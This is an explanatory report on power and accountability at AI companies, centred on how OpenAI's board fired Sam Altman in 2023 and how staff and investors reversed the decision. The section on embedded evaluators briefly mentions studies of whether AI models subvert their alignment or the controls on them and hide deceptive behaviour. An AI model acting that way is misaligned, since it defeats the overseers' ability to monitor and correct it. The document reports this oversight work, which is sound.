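# Founder-CEOs, staff and boards in AI companies: who holds power and who answers for it

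## Who holds power in an AI company, on paper and in practice

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are corporations, and under corporate law each has a board of directors that hires the chief executive and can dismiss them. Some have added to this structure because their founders thought the technology too dangerous to leave to the profit motive. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, placed its business under a nonprofit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a trust the right to appoint a majority of its directors. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's co-founder and chief executive, but pressure from staff, executives and investors brought him back within five days.

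OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but that right did little to determine the outcome. Formal power is what bylaws, share rights and statutes entitle someone to decide, while practical power is what someone can make happen, given who would leave, provide money or refuse to cooperate. In most companies the two are similar enough that the distinction rarely matters. They tend to differ more when the company is run by a founder-CEO, a chief executive who also co-founded the company and whose standing rests partly on that.

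### What directors do, and for whom

*Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (Hamdani and Kastiel, 2023) explains that boards appoint the chief executive, monitor that person's performance, set the pay and approve major transactions, but do not run the company. In law, the chief executive is the board's delegate. The board must oversee the chief executive, however valuable, as *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, written by two lawyers and a governance scholar for CLS Blue Sky Blog, stresses.

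Directors have fiduciary duties, the duties of someone who manages something on behalf of others. They must make decisions carefully and put the interests they serve ahead of their own. The kind of company determines whose interests those are.

In an ordinary startup, the board answers to the stockholders. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which venture capital firms buy preferred shares that come with board seats and vetoes over some decisions. The same firms often hold most of the votes. They have money at stake, and they can remove directors who displease them.

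In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Fan and Nguyen point out that the statute sets no weight for the public benefit and leaves the balancing to the board. They also doubt that anyone can measure progress towards "benefiting humanity" well enough to police it. PBC status by itself therefore lets directors put safety ahead of profit but seldom compels them to. A company can bind its directors more tightly in its charter. OpenAI did this in 2025, under terms agreed with the California Attorney General (2025), and its charter now requires its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters.

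A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duties to the organisation and its charitable purpose, and if the nonprofit controls a business, they must run it for that purpose even at investors' expense. But these duties are weakly enforced. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) reviews who could enforce them. Delaware's attorney general can act against directors who breach their duties, but the state is "remarkably hands-off" with its nonprofits. The federal tax authority focuses on whether the purpose is charitable and much less on which charitable purpose it is. Private parties can rarely sue.

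### Why a founder-CEO is hard to remove

A founder-CEO's plainest protection against dismissal is voting control. Under a dual-class share structure, one class of shares carries more votes than the other, so a founder can sell most of a company and keep control of it. Mark Zuckerberg held about 60% of the votes at Facebook when Hamdani and Kastiel wrote, so he could elect the board that had the power to dismiss him. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* records that on 10 November 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked a Paris audience whether they would trust technology more from a nonprofit or from a company "entirely controlled by one human being". Smith was praising OpenAI, whose board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, a week later.

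Many founders have no such votes and are still very hard to remove. Hamdani and Kastiel explain this with the idea of a "superstar CEO", a chief executive whom investors and directors believe to be uniquely valuable to the company. Their argument applies even if the belief is false. A director who holds it will think that losing or even alienating the chief executive would damage the company, and will hesitate to back her own judgement against his. Shareholders would normally punish such a deferential board, but they share the belief and leave the board alone. If this is right, even conscientious directors with no ties to the chief executive may defer to him, and appointing more independent directors will not solve the problem.

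Their best evidence comes from Netflix, where shareholders gave majority support to 25 governance proposals between 2013 and 2020 and the company consistently disregarded the results. Shareholders still kept re-electing its co-founder Reed Hastings, who owned under 2% of the shares. At Oracle, a majority voted against Larry Ellison's pay six years running and re-elected him to the board by wide margins at the same meetings. These are hand-picked cases, and the votes on pay and governance were not binding. But shareholders recorded their wishes and then declined to enforce them, as the theory predicts.

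The theory also predicts that such power will end once investors lose faith in the chief executive, and that it will never allow harm greater than the chief executive's supposed contribution. Netflix agreed to change its governance in early 2022, around the time its share price fell sharply.

Hamdani and Kastiel take no position on whether superstar chief executives deserve the belief placed in them, and the research they survey is mixed. Markets react worse to a chief executive's sudden death or illness when that person is young and new to the job, or when the industry depends heavily on skilled people, as AI does. But shareholders gain on average from the sudden loss of a long-serving, entrenched chief executive.

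Courts have found the idea of a superstar CEO easier to recognise than to apply. In January 2024 a Delaware judge, Kathaleen McCormick, drew on it in *Tornetta v. Musk* when she treated Elon Musk as a controller of Tesla in deciding on his own pay deal. She also warned that the concept "should not be deployed far and wide". Keilty (2025), in *Starstruck*, objects that her opinion gives no clear test for telling a superstar from a merely talented manager. Hamdani and Kastiel worry that any special rule for superstar CEOs would have the same problem, and add that courts would gain little by restraining a power that already has limits.

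Chen Wang, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (2025), has less faith in those limits, because investors will tolerate a great deal from a company whose value is soaring. Wang's proposals include a stricter definition of director independence that counts social and reputational ties. Such a definition might rule out a chief executive's friends, but a director who has never met the founder socially and simply thinks the company would fail without him would still count as independent. Delaware's legislature has meanwhile moved the other way with Senate Bill 21, which made it harder to sue over breach of fiduciary duty.

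The superstar argument needs some adapting to fit OpenAI, because it relies heavily on shareholders, and no shareholder could vote OpenAI's directors out. The theory as written implies that its board should have been unusually free to act. But the belief that the company could not do without Altman remained, and staff and funders can hold that belief as well as shareholders can. A founder has often recruited the senior people personally, and they may leave with him. He also decides much of what the directors hear, since they learn about the company largely from the managers they supervise.

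### How employees gain influence without a vote

Staff at an AI company do not normally elect its directors. They have influence because they are hard to replace and free to leave. Few people know how to build a frontier model, rivals compete to hire them, and California, where OpenAI is based, voids nearly every contract that would bar a worker from joining a competitor. Karen Brenner, a governance specialist at New York University, said in Confino (2023), *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, that the whole enterprise comes into question if "the talent pool walks out the door". Staff can use this as leverage by making an exit threat, a credible statement that they will leave unless someone meets a demand. A post by lawyers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog described the exit threat by OpenAI's staff as "informal unionization without the actual union".

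Startups pay staff partly in shares or similar interests, which they cannot sell on a stock exchange while the company is private. They usually have to wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which employees and early holders can sell to investors at an agreed price. In autumn 2023 OpenAI was preparing such a sale at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion, so employees with a stake in it had a strong reason to want the company intact and its investors calm. Aprill and colleagues remark that the staff's protest might have meant more if they had not had an interest in cashing in. This is a fair caution about motive, but it cannot show what any particular employee was thinking.

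### OpenAI in autumn 2023

In June 2023, Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (quoted in Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*). The board did have that power on paper.

The nonprofit, OpenAI Inc., owned a small company called OpenAI GP LLC. That company was the general partner of OpenAI LP, the partner with the right to manage it, and it also managed a further subsidiary in which Microsoft had a minority position. Whoever sat on the nonprofit's board therefore governed everything below. Ownership had little to do with it: the campaign group Not For Private Gain, citing 2023 reporting, puts the nonprofit's equity at about 2%. Investors had accepted these terms in writing. When OpenAI (2019) set up the partnership, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their money, and everyone who invested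 or worked there signed an agreement that the mission came first. The operating agreement for Microsoft's subsidiary advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". (OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025, though the nonprofit still appoints the directors of the commercial company.)

The rules for using this power are in the nonprofit's bylaws of January 2016, filed with California's charity regulator in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The nonprofit had no stock. Its only "members" were its directors, and the members elected and removed directors. A majority of members could act by written consent, without a meeting or notice to the others. When acting as the board, the same people could act without a meeting only if every director agreed, and a special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to each director, including a chief executive who sat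 on the board.

Together these provisions let a majority act by surprise. It could sign a consent removing the other directors and then, as the entire board, agree unanimously to dismiss the chief executive, whom the board could remove "with or without cause". The 2016 text may no longer have been in force in 2023. It allows at most seven directors, and OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the members had presumably amended it by then. But the Economist article *Non-profit motives*, published during the crisis, describes a board whose majority could add or remove directors.

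The directors who could form that majority had changed. In 2019 the eight directors were Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and five outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley. Karnofsky, Hoffman and Zilis later left, Hoffman in March 2023 over possible conflicts with his investments. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, joined in 2021. That left the three co-founders and three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. The independent directors were not executives of the company and, by OpenAI's own account, held no equity in it. The five outsiders of 2019 had been a majority on their own, but the three independent directors needed the vote of one co-founder, and in November 2023 Sutskever joined them.

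Nobody outside OpenAI's boardroom had a formal say. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, much of it as cloud computing, but had no seat on the board. Aprill and colleagues say it held 49% of the subsidiary, while Fan and Nguyen say it had a right to up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered part of its investment. Under either account, Microsoft could not vote on directors. Legal experts in Reuters' *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* said that few people could force OpenAI to change its governance, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was not one of them. Confino gives a longer list of what investors could do without a formal say.

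| Who | Formal power | Practical power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit board | Remove directors and the chief executive; govern every subsidiary | Only as much as staff and funders would go along with |
| Altman | One vote in six; ran the company subject to the board | Loyalty of staff, confidence of investors, much of the directors' information |
| Staff | None over the board | Could resign together |
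| Microsoft | None over the board | Could withhold computing, press for changes, and hire anyone who left |
| Other investors | None over the board | Could hold back future money where their contracts allowed, and lobby |

People can hold power without being accountable for it. They are accountable only when another party can find out what they did, demand reasons, and impose consequences. The power to punish is dangerous to everyone when the party holding it can't find out what happened. A party that can find out but has no way to punish is only an observer.

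OpenAI's staff and Microsoft could impose severe consequences on the board, but they had no right to see what the directors had seen or to require an explanation. Nobody had the job of asking staff or Microsoft to justify their own choices either. Apart from the attorneys general, the directors formally answered to almost no one. Delaware allows only a charity's members to sue on its behalf, and OpenAI's members were its directors. Under the 2016 bylaws, a director who lost her seat lost her membership at the same time, so even the colleagues most likely to object would have struggled to bring a case.

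Of the people in the table, only Altman was fully accountable under the documents. The board could question and dismiss him, and each director had a right to inspect the company's books and records. That right is most useful to a director who already knows what to look for. Toner testified in court in May 2026 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

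## How directors learn what the chief executive is doing

Directors are part-time, and most of what they know about a company comes from the people who run it. In 2023, Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and sat on its board with McCauley and Toner, yet he had seldom spoken to either of them that year before they began to discuss Altman's conduct. He said in a deposition in October 2025 that McCauley had come to OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings.

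Suppose an engineer notices that a model has been released without its safety review. She tells her manager, who tells an executive, who tells the chief executive. He then decides whether the board hears about it, who presents it and how much time it gets. News can get lost at any of these steps without bad intent, because people soften bad news for their bosses and board meetings are short. But only the chief executive talks to everyone involved. If he leaves an item off the agenda, the directors won't notice that anything is missing. He can tell an executive that the lawyers have cleared a release, or tell one director what another thinks. If what he says is false, nobody will find out until two of the people he spoke to compare what he told them.

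OpenAI's independent directors came to believe that Altman did these things. Much of the evidence comes from a trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, had sued the company, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had abandoned its charitable purpose in turning to profit. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether the board was right to fire Altman, though it watched recorded testimony from Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. They testified under oath, but long after the events, and Murati now has her own AI startup.

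### The directors' complaints

Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter and was not surprised, according to Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. Toner was used to the board knowing little, and had concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) has similar testimony from Shivon Zilis, then also a director, who said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release it had not been told about. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness.

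Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the firing, gave OpenAI's answer in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that ChatGPT had started as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair explanation of why nobody thought to ask the board. But Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and almost certainly knew about the launch, so "the board did not know" means that the outside directors did not know. The episode is weak evidence of deceit and better evidence that Altman expected the outside directors to do very little.

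Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The company replied that the ownership structure was temporary and that Altman had not invested in the fund and had no financial interest in it. It moved control of the fund to someone else in 2024. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's more general testimony that she and her colleagues worried about Altman's failure to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed the related point at trial that Altman had told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning an indirect interest.

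Directors are supposed to judge for themselves whether an arrangement is a conflict of interest, and they can't do that if they don't know about it. This is true even if OpenAI is right that Altman made nothing from the fund.

The directors' safety concerns centred on the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), an internal committee that reviewed models before release. Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the DSB had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that this model posed no great risk, but that the company needed to show it would follow its own process as the technology grew more powerful. The directors learned of the release by accident. An employee took McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, according to a New Yorker investigation from April 2026 quoted in the blogger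 Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Because Microsoft made the release, the complaint against Altman is that he did not mention it to the board, despite having spent many hours briefing them.

The other safety complaint concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model from autumn 2023. Molo alleged that Altman released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer said a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe, or incomplete information from its chief executive. Both answers assumed that Molo's facts were correct. Sutskever, who had written about the episode for the directors, admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB.

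There was also a real disagreement about whether Toner should stay on the board. In October 2023 she published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point told Altman he supported removing her. McCauley testified that Altman lied to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner out. The directors could check that claim without help from staff, because McCauley knew what she had said. Toner voted to dismiss Altman after he had been discussing her removal, and a sceptic can reasonably discount her judgement for that.

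The directors were also alarmed to discover that Altman had agreed, when he became chief executive, to resign if his co-founders Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. The directors thought he had in effect appointed a second board. All three co-founders confirmed the agreement to the New Yorker, though Brockman called it informal and said Altman had volunteered it.

Altman has given few detailed answers. The Mendocino Voice reports that Molo listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had said under oath that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. When The Verge asked why the board had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for the board. People on a call after the firing told the New Yorker that the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception and he answered, "I can't change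 my personality." Altman does not recall saying it.

### Why they fired him

The board's public statement in November 2023 said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. In her testimony, McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and alarm among senior staff. She also said that others in the company had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. Swift (2026) reports that a witness that same day spoke of "a toxic culture of lying".

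McCauley's central argument was that the board could not make informed decisions once it stopped believing management's reports, because the directors oversaw the business mainly through those reports. On this view, it matters little that the unreviewed model in India was harmless, since the directors could not count on hearing about the next one.

No single incident proves the case. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the evidence as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Colleagues with a grievance could probably compile such a list about many busy executives, but this one is harder to dismiss because people who were not allies reached the same conclusion. Dario Amodei, who was never close to Sutskever, wrote in his own notes that the problem with OpenAI was "Sam himself".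 Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, co-founded Anthropic and is now one of Altman's main competitors, but he fell out with Altman before they were competitors.

### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He told the lawyers that it had not seemed feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At trial he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, according to RTÉ. According to his deposition, the memo came about after he talked to the independent directors about Altman and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, or perhaps all three together, asked him for supporting screenshots.

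Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. When Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, in a disappearing email. He left out Altman, and by extension Altman's ally Brockman, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he knew of them.

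The New Yorker's figure, which Mowshowitz repeats, is about seventy pages, probably because it includes a memo criticising Brockman that Sutskever also wrote and sent to the board. The 52 pages cover Altman alone. That would make the Brockman memo about eighteen pages, though nobody gave its length at the deposition. Various lawyers had copies of it, but Musk's lawyers did not.

Most of the memo on Altman came from one person. Sutskever said that he got most or all of the screenshots from Murati, and he thought that these included texts between Altman and Brockman. She was also his source for much of the story around them:

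| What Sutskever wrote | How he knew | Whom he did not ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive | Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, thought about the DSB | Murati | Kwon |
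| Altman set Murati and Daniela Amodei, a former OpenAI executive, against each other | Murati | Not discussed in the deposition |
| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would run | Sutskever's own experience | Does not apply |

When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. He had fully believed Murati. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several colleagues, including the research executive Bob McGrew, but he did not know whether they had. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

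Murati's complaints may still have been accurate. She repeated the core of them under oath, saying that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her. Sutskever was apparently not the directors' only source, since Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview, quoted by The Verge, that executives had given the board evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations". But Murati, the main witness for the complaints, wanted Altman to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification after they fired him. The directors would have been in a much better position if they had found out beforehand that she did not support firing him.

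### Was the secrecy worth it?

The directors had good reasons to keep quiet. Their majority depended on Sutskever, who worked with Altman every day. If Altman had heard of the plan, he would have needed to win over only one person. Murati and the other executives who had complained still reported to him, and one section of the memo was about "subtle retaliation" against Murati for her feedback. If the directors had started interviewing Kwon, Lightcap and McGrew, one of them would quite possibly have told Altman within the day.

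But the same secrecy meant that nobody checked the claims with people who might have disputed them. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the firing, but within days most of them had threatened to leave. The board's one sentence about candour could not persuade people who had never seen the memo, and the directors could not publish the memo without exposing Murati.

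McCauley knew first-hand what she had said about Toner and what Altman had left out about India, and Toner knew how she had learned of ChatGPT. Before the vote, the directors could have written a one-page explanation based on these three incidents, without exposing any executive, and asked an outside lawyer to check it. There may have been legal reasons for caution, and the incidents might have looked petty on their own, but staff would have had some facts to argue about. The directors could also have put Altman on leave during an investigation, which would have let them interview people openly. That might well have set off the same revolt, but the directors would have been asking staff to wait for its findings, not to accept a decision already made.

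### Other ways for information to reach a board

The simplest remedy is for directors to talk to staff without the chief executive in the room. McCauley heard about India this way, but only because an employee happened to catch her on the way out. A board can make these conversations routine by meeting the heads of safety and security alone several times a year and by telling staff which director to contact. As with Sutskever's memo, somebody still has to find out whether what staff allege is true, and three outsiders with other jobs are badly placed to do that.

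Many large companies give this work to an internal audit function. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should do the same. By internal audit he means a team that checks whether the company's risk management works. The team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. Schuett places internal audit in a standard scheme called the Three Lines Model. The first line makes the product and is responsible for managing its risks. The second line, which at an AI company would include safety and compliance teams, supports and challenges the first. Internal audit, the third line, takes no part in the core work and tells the board how well the other two lines are doing their jobs.

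An audit team at OpenAI could have compared the list of every model released in 2023 with the DSB's records and reported any gaps to the directors. That would have settled the question about GPT-4 Turbo, which Sutskever still could not answer two years later. Schuett adds that internal audit could act as a contact point for whistleblowers. An employee worried about India could then go to the auditors, who could check the concern without revealing who had raised it.

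Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows things down, depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice, and can be captured by senior management. Capture seems the most serious of these limits at a company with a powerful founder-CEO. Auditors who depend on the CEO for their budget and promotion will not be independent, whatever the organisation chart looks like, so the board would have to control both. The studies that Schuett cites link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but he found no earlier study of its benefits and limits at frontier AI companies. Internal audit would also have done little about a private remark from Altman to one director about another, because auditors check processes and the remark was not part of one.

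### Outside evaluators inside the company

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outsiders inside their companies. Before then, evaluators usually tested models on terms the company set. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the model, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. But METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its write-up that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

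In September, Anthropic promised evaluators deeper access, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. More than a hundred researchers and others then signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose what access they had.

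Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff received access similar to an employee's, with company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto them. Anthropic says it does not publish everything itself because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

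OpenAI followed on 16 November with more restricted terms. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI had already explained in September that it wanted time to fix what assessors found before the public read about it. Such delays are normal for security flaws, but delaying a finding that a company skipped its own safety review mainly helps the company.

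Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them during training, testing and use inside the company. Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which should help readers judge how much a restriction mattered. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to find out how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce will give its conclusions to the company and to the public.

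Altman had promised "employee level" access, and safety researchers told NPR that the pilot programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), although he praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of it. OpenAI says the pilot meets its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but the accord's commitments are weaker than Altman's pledge.

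These evaluators are useful to directors because the chief executive does not write their reports. They could discover that a review had been skipped for a model, though probably not that the chief executive owned a fund or had misquoted a colleague. The published reports may also omit the passages a board most needs, since a company will want to redact confidential details of its weaknesses. Confidentiality is no reason to keep those details from directors, who would do better to get the full findings directly from the evaluators than to wait for management to pass them on.

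## How OpenAI's staff and executives reversed the firing of Sam Altman

On Thursday 16 November 2023, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, an account of evidence from the Musk trial. The four directors were in their strongest position that evening, because they had a majority of the six-member board and a successor who already ran much of the company, and Altman knew nothing about it. By late the following Tuesday, Altman was set to return and three of the four were leaving the board.

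### Friday: the announcement

The directors told Altman he was fired on a video call at about noon San Francisco time on Friday. Sutskever told Brockman soon afterwards, and the board then announced its decision. OpenAI (2023) gave one sentence of explanation, about Altman's lack of candour with the board, and much more space to Murati. The directors expressed "the utmost confidence" in her and expected a "seamless transition".

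The directors had also removed Brockman from the board, but announced that he would keep his job and report to the new chief executive. Staying would have meant working for the people who had just fired his closest ally, and he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed news that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

Altman testified in 2026 that the firing was an "incredible betrayal". He said the board had offered little justification beyond the claim that he had not been forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Sutskever defended the decision at a company-wide meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover.

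On Friday night the board's opponents still had little leverage over it, because only Brockman and three researchers had left, out of about 770 people. The directors could have published more of their reasons, opened talks with Altman on their own terms, or waited for people to calm down.

### The executives ask for reasons

All of those options depended on the executives running the company, who repeatedly asked the board for specifics and got nothing in writing. Management told staff in an internal memo that the cause was not "malfeasance", and two days later the next chief executive the board appointed said that it was not a disagreement about safety either. Both denials may have been accurate, since the directors' complaint was about honesty, but they made the firing look more arbitrary.

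Murati could have helped the board more than anyone. Toner testified, as Field reports, that Murati told the directors she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati could have done this herself, because staff would have accepted the decision more readily if she had told them that her own complaints were behind much of it. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see how others would react and did not realise how much their reaction depended on her.

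Murati had not wanted Altman dismissed, although she is often said to have changed sides. In September 2022 she had written down her complaints about his management in a document that she apparently gave directly to him. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to lead with clarity. That does not excuse her silence towards her own team, who were deciding whom to believe without knowing where the case against Altman had come from.

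At a meeting with the directors, the executives argued that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, and that its destruction would go against its mission. Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled the exchange and thought she had put it even more directly.

In principle, Toner had a point. The directors owed their duties to a charitable purpose, which did not guarantee the survival of any particular company. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that rival instead. Sutskever said that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that at that moment his answer was "definitely 'No'". This seems to be the stronger objection, because a director who tells people that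 their company may have to close owes them an explanation of why the circumstances are extreme enough, and the board was not offering explanations. The executives had warned Toner of a collapse, and she had replied, in effect, that it would not change her mind. They later quoted her remark to the entire staff.

### Saturday: Altman's campaign and the call to Anthropic

Altman ran his campaign from his house in San Francisco. The New Yorker's investigation describes a group that included lawyers, former staff, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. Lehane encouraged Altman to post on social media, and Chesky sent a journalist unflattering information about the board. Altman reportedly told Murati that his team was researching her and the people behind his removal, though he does not remember saying so. He insisted several times that every director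 who had voted against him should resign.

Investors also wanted Altman back. Thrive Capital, which was leading the planned sale of employees' shares, worked with Microsoft for his return, and the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global pushed for it separately. None of them had a vote, but they drew up a list of possible new directors in case the board changed, including Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Employees posted hearts online in support of Altman, and many wrote that "OpenAI is nothing without its people".

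By Saturday the board was bargaining. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but then let a deadline pass. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that night that OpenAI was "optimistic" about getting Altman and Brockman back, according to Fortune (2023). If The Verge's report is right, the directors badly weakened their position by showing within about a day that they might give way, and they got nothing in return. Altman did think they might give way, because on Sunday he complained to Murati that the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

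The directors also looked for a solution that did not involve Altman, and held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies. Sutskever, who was on the call, placed it on Saturday or possibly Sunday and remembered both Dario and Daniela Amodei taking part. Drew points out in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that the deal would have let Anthropic take over the leadership of OpenAI and might have made Dario Amodei its chief executive. Sutskever said that Anthropic's side expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles, though he did not know what they were. The talks ended almost at once.

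The witnesses disagree about how much the board wanted a merger. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea, that the other directors were a lot more supportive, and that Toner seemed the keenest. After his deposition became public, Toner denied in a social media post, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, that she had made the call happen or that the other directors had favoured a merger. Sutskever did not claim to know which side had made the first approach, so his testimony does little to contradict her on that point. Their dispute about the mood of the call rests on their differing memories. A merger would probably have made the revolt worse, because staff who were angry at losing Altman would have been working for people who had left OpenAI after falling out with him.

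### Sunday: the board chooses Emmett Shear

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, joined Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, in pressing the board to reinstate both men and then resign. She also set about rehiring Altman, and told him that D'Angelo knew about it.

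D'Angelo had become the board's main link to the other side. Altman wrote to Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", meaning a new set of directors. Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that his version did not work and that they needed to prepare for "plan b". Altman also wanted the board to clear him of wrongdoing, which the directors could not easily do without retracting the only reason they had given for firing him.

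The trial exhibits include 78 texts between Altman and Murati from these hours. Altman asked her to indicate whether things were going "directionally good or bad", adding that Nadella was anxious. "Directionally very bad," she answered. "Sam this is very bad." He asked to join the meeting, and she told him that the directors did not want him there. He offered to walk away if that would help. She wrote that they wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and that it would be a "rando twitch guy". (Field puts the exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning. The exhibit's clock was probably set to Greenwich time, which would make it Sunday evening in California, before the appointment became public.)

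In another of these texts, Murati told Altman that the board had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". The directors had therefore explained their reasons to at least one executive by Sunday night, though perhaps only in conversation.

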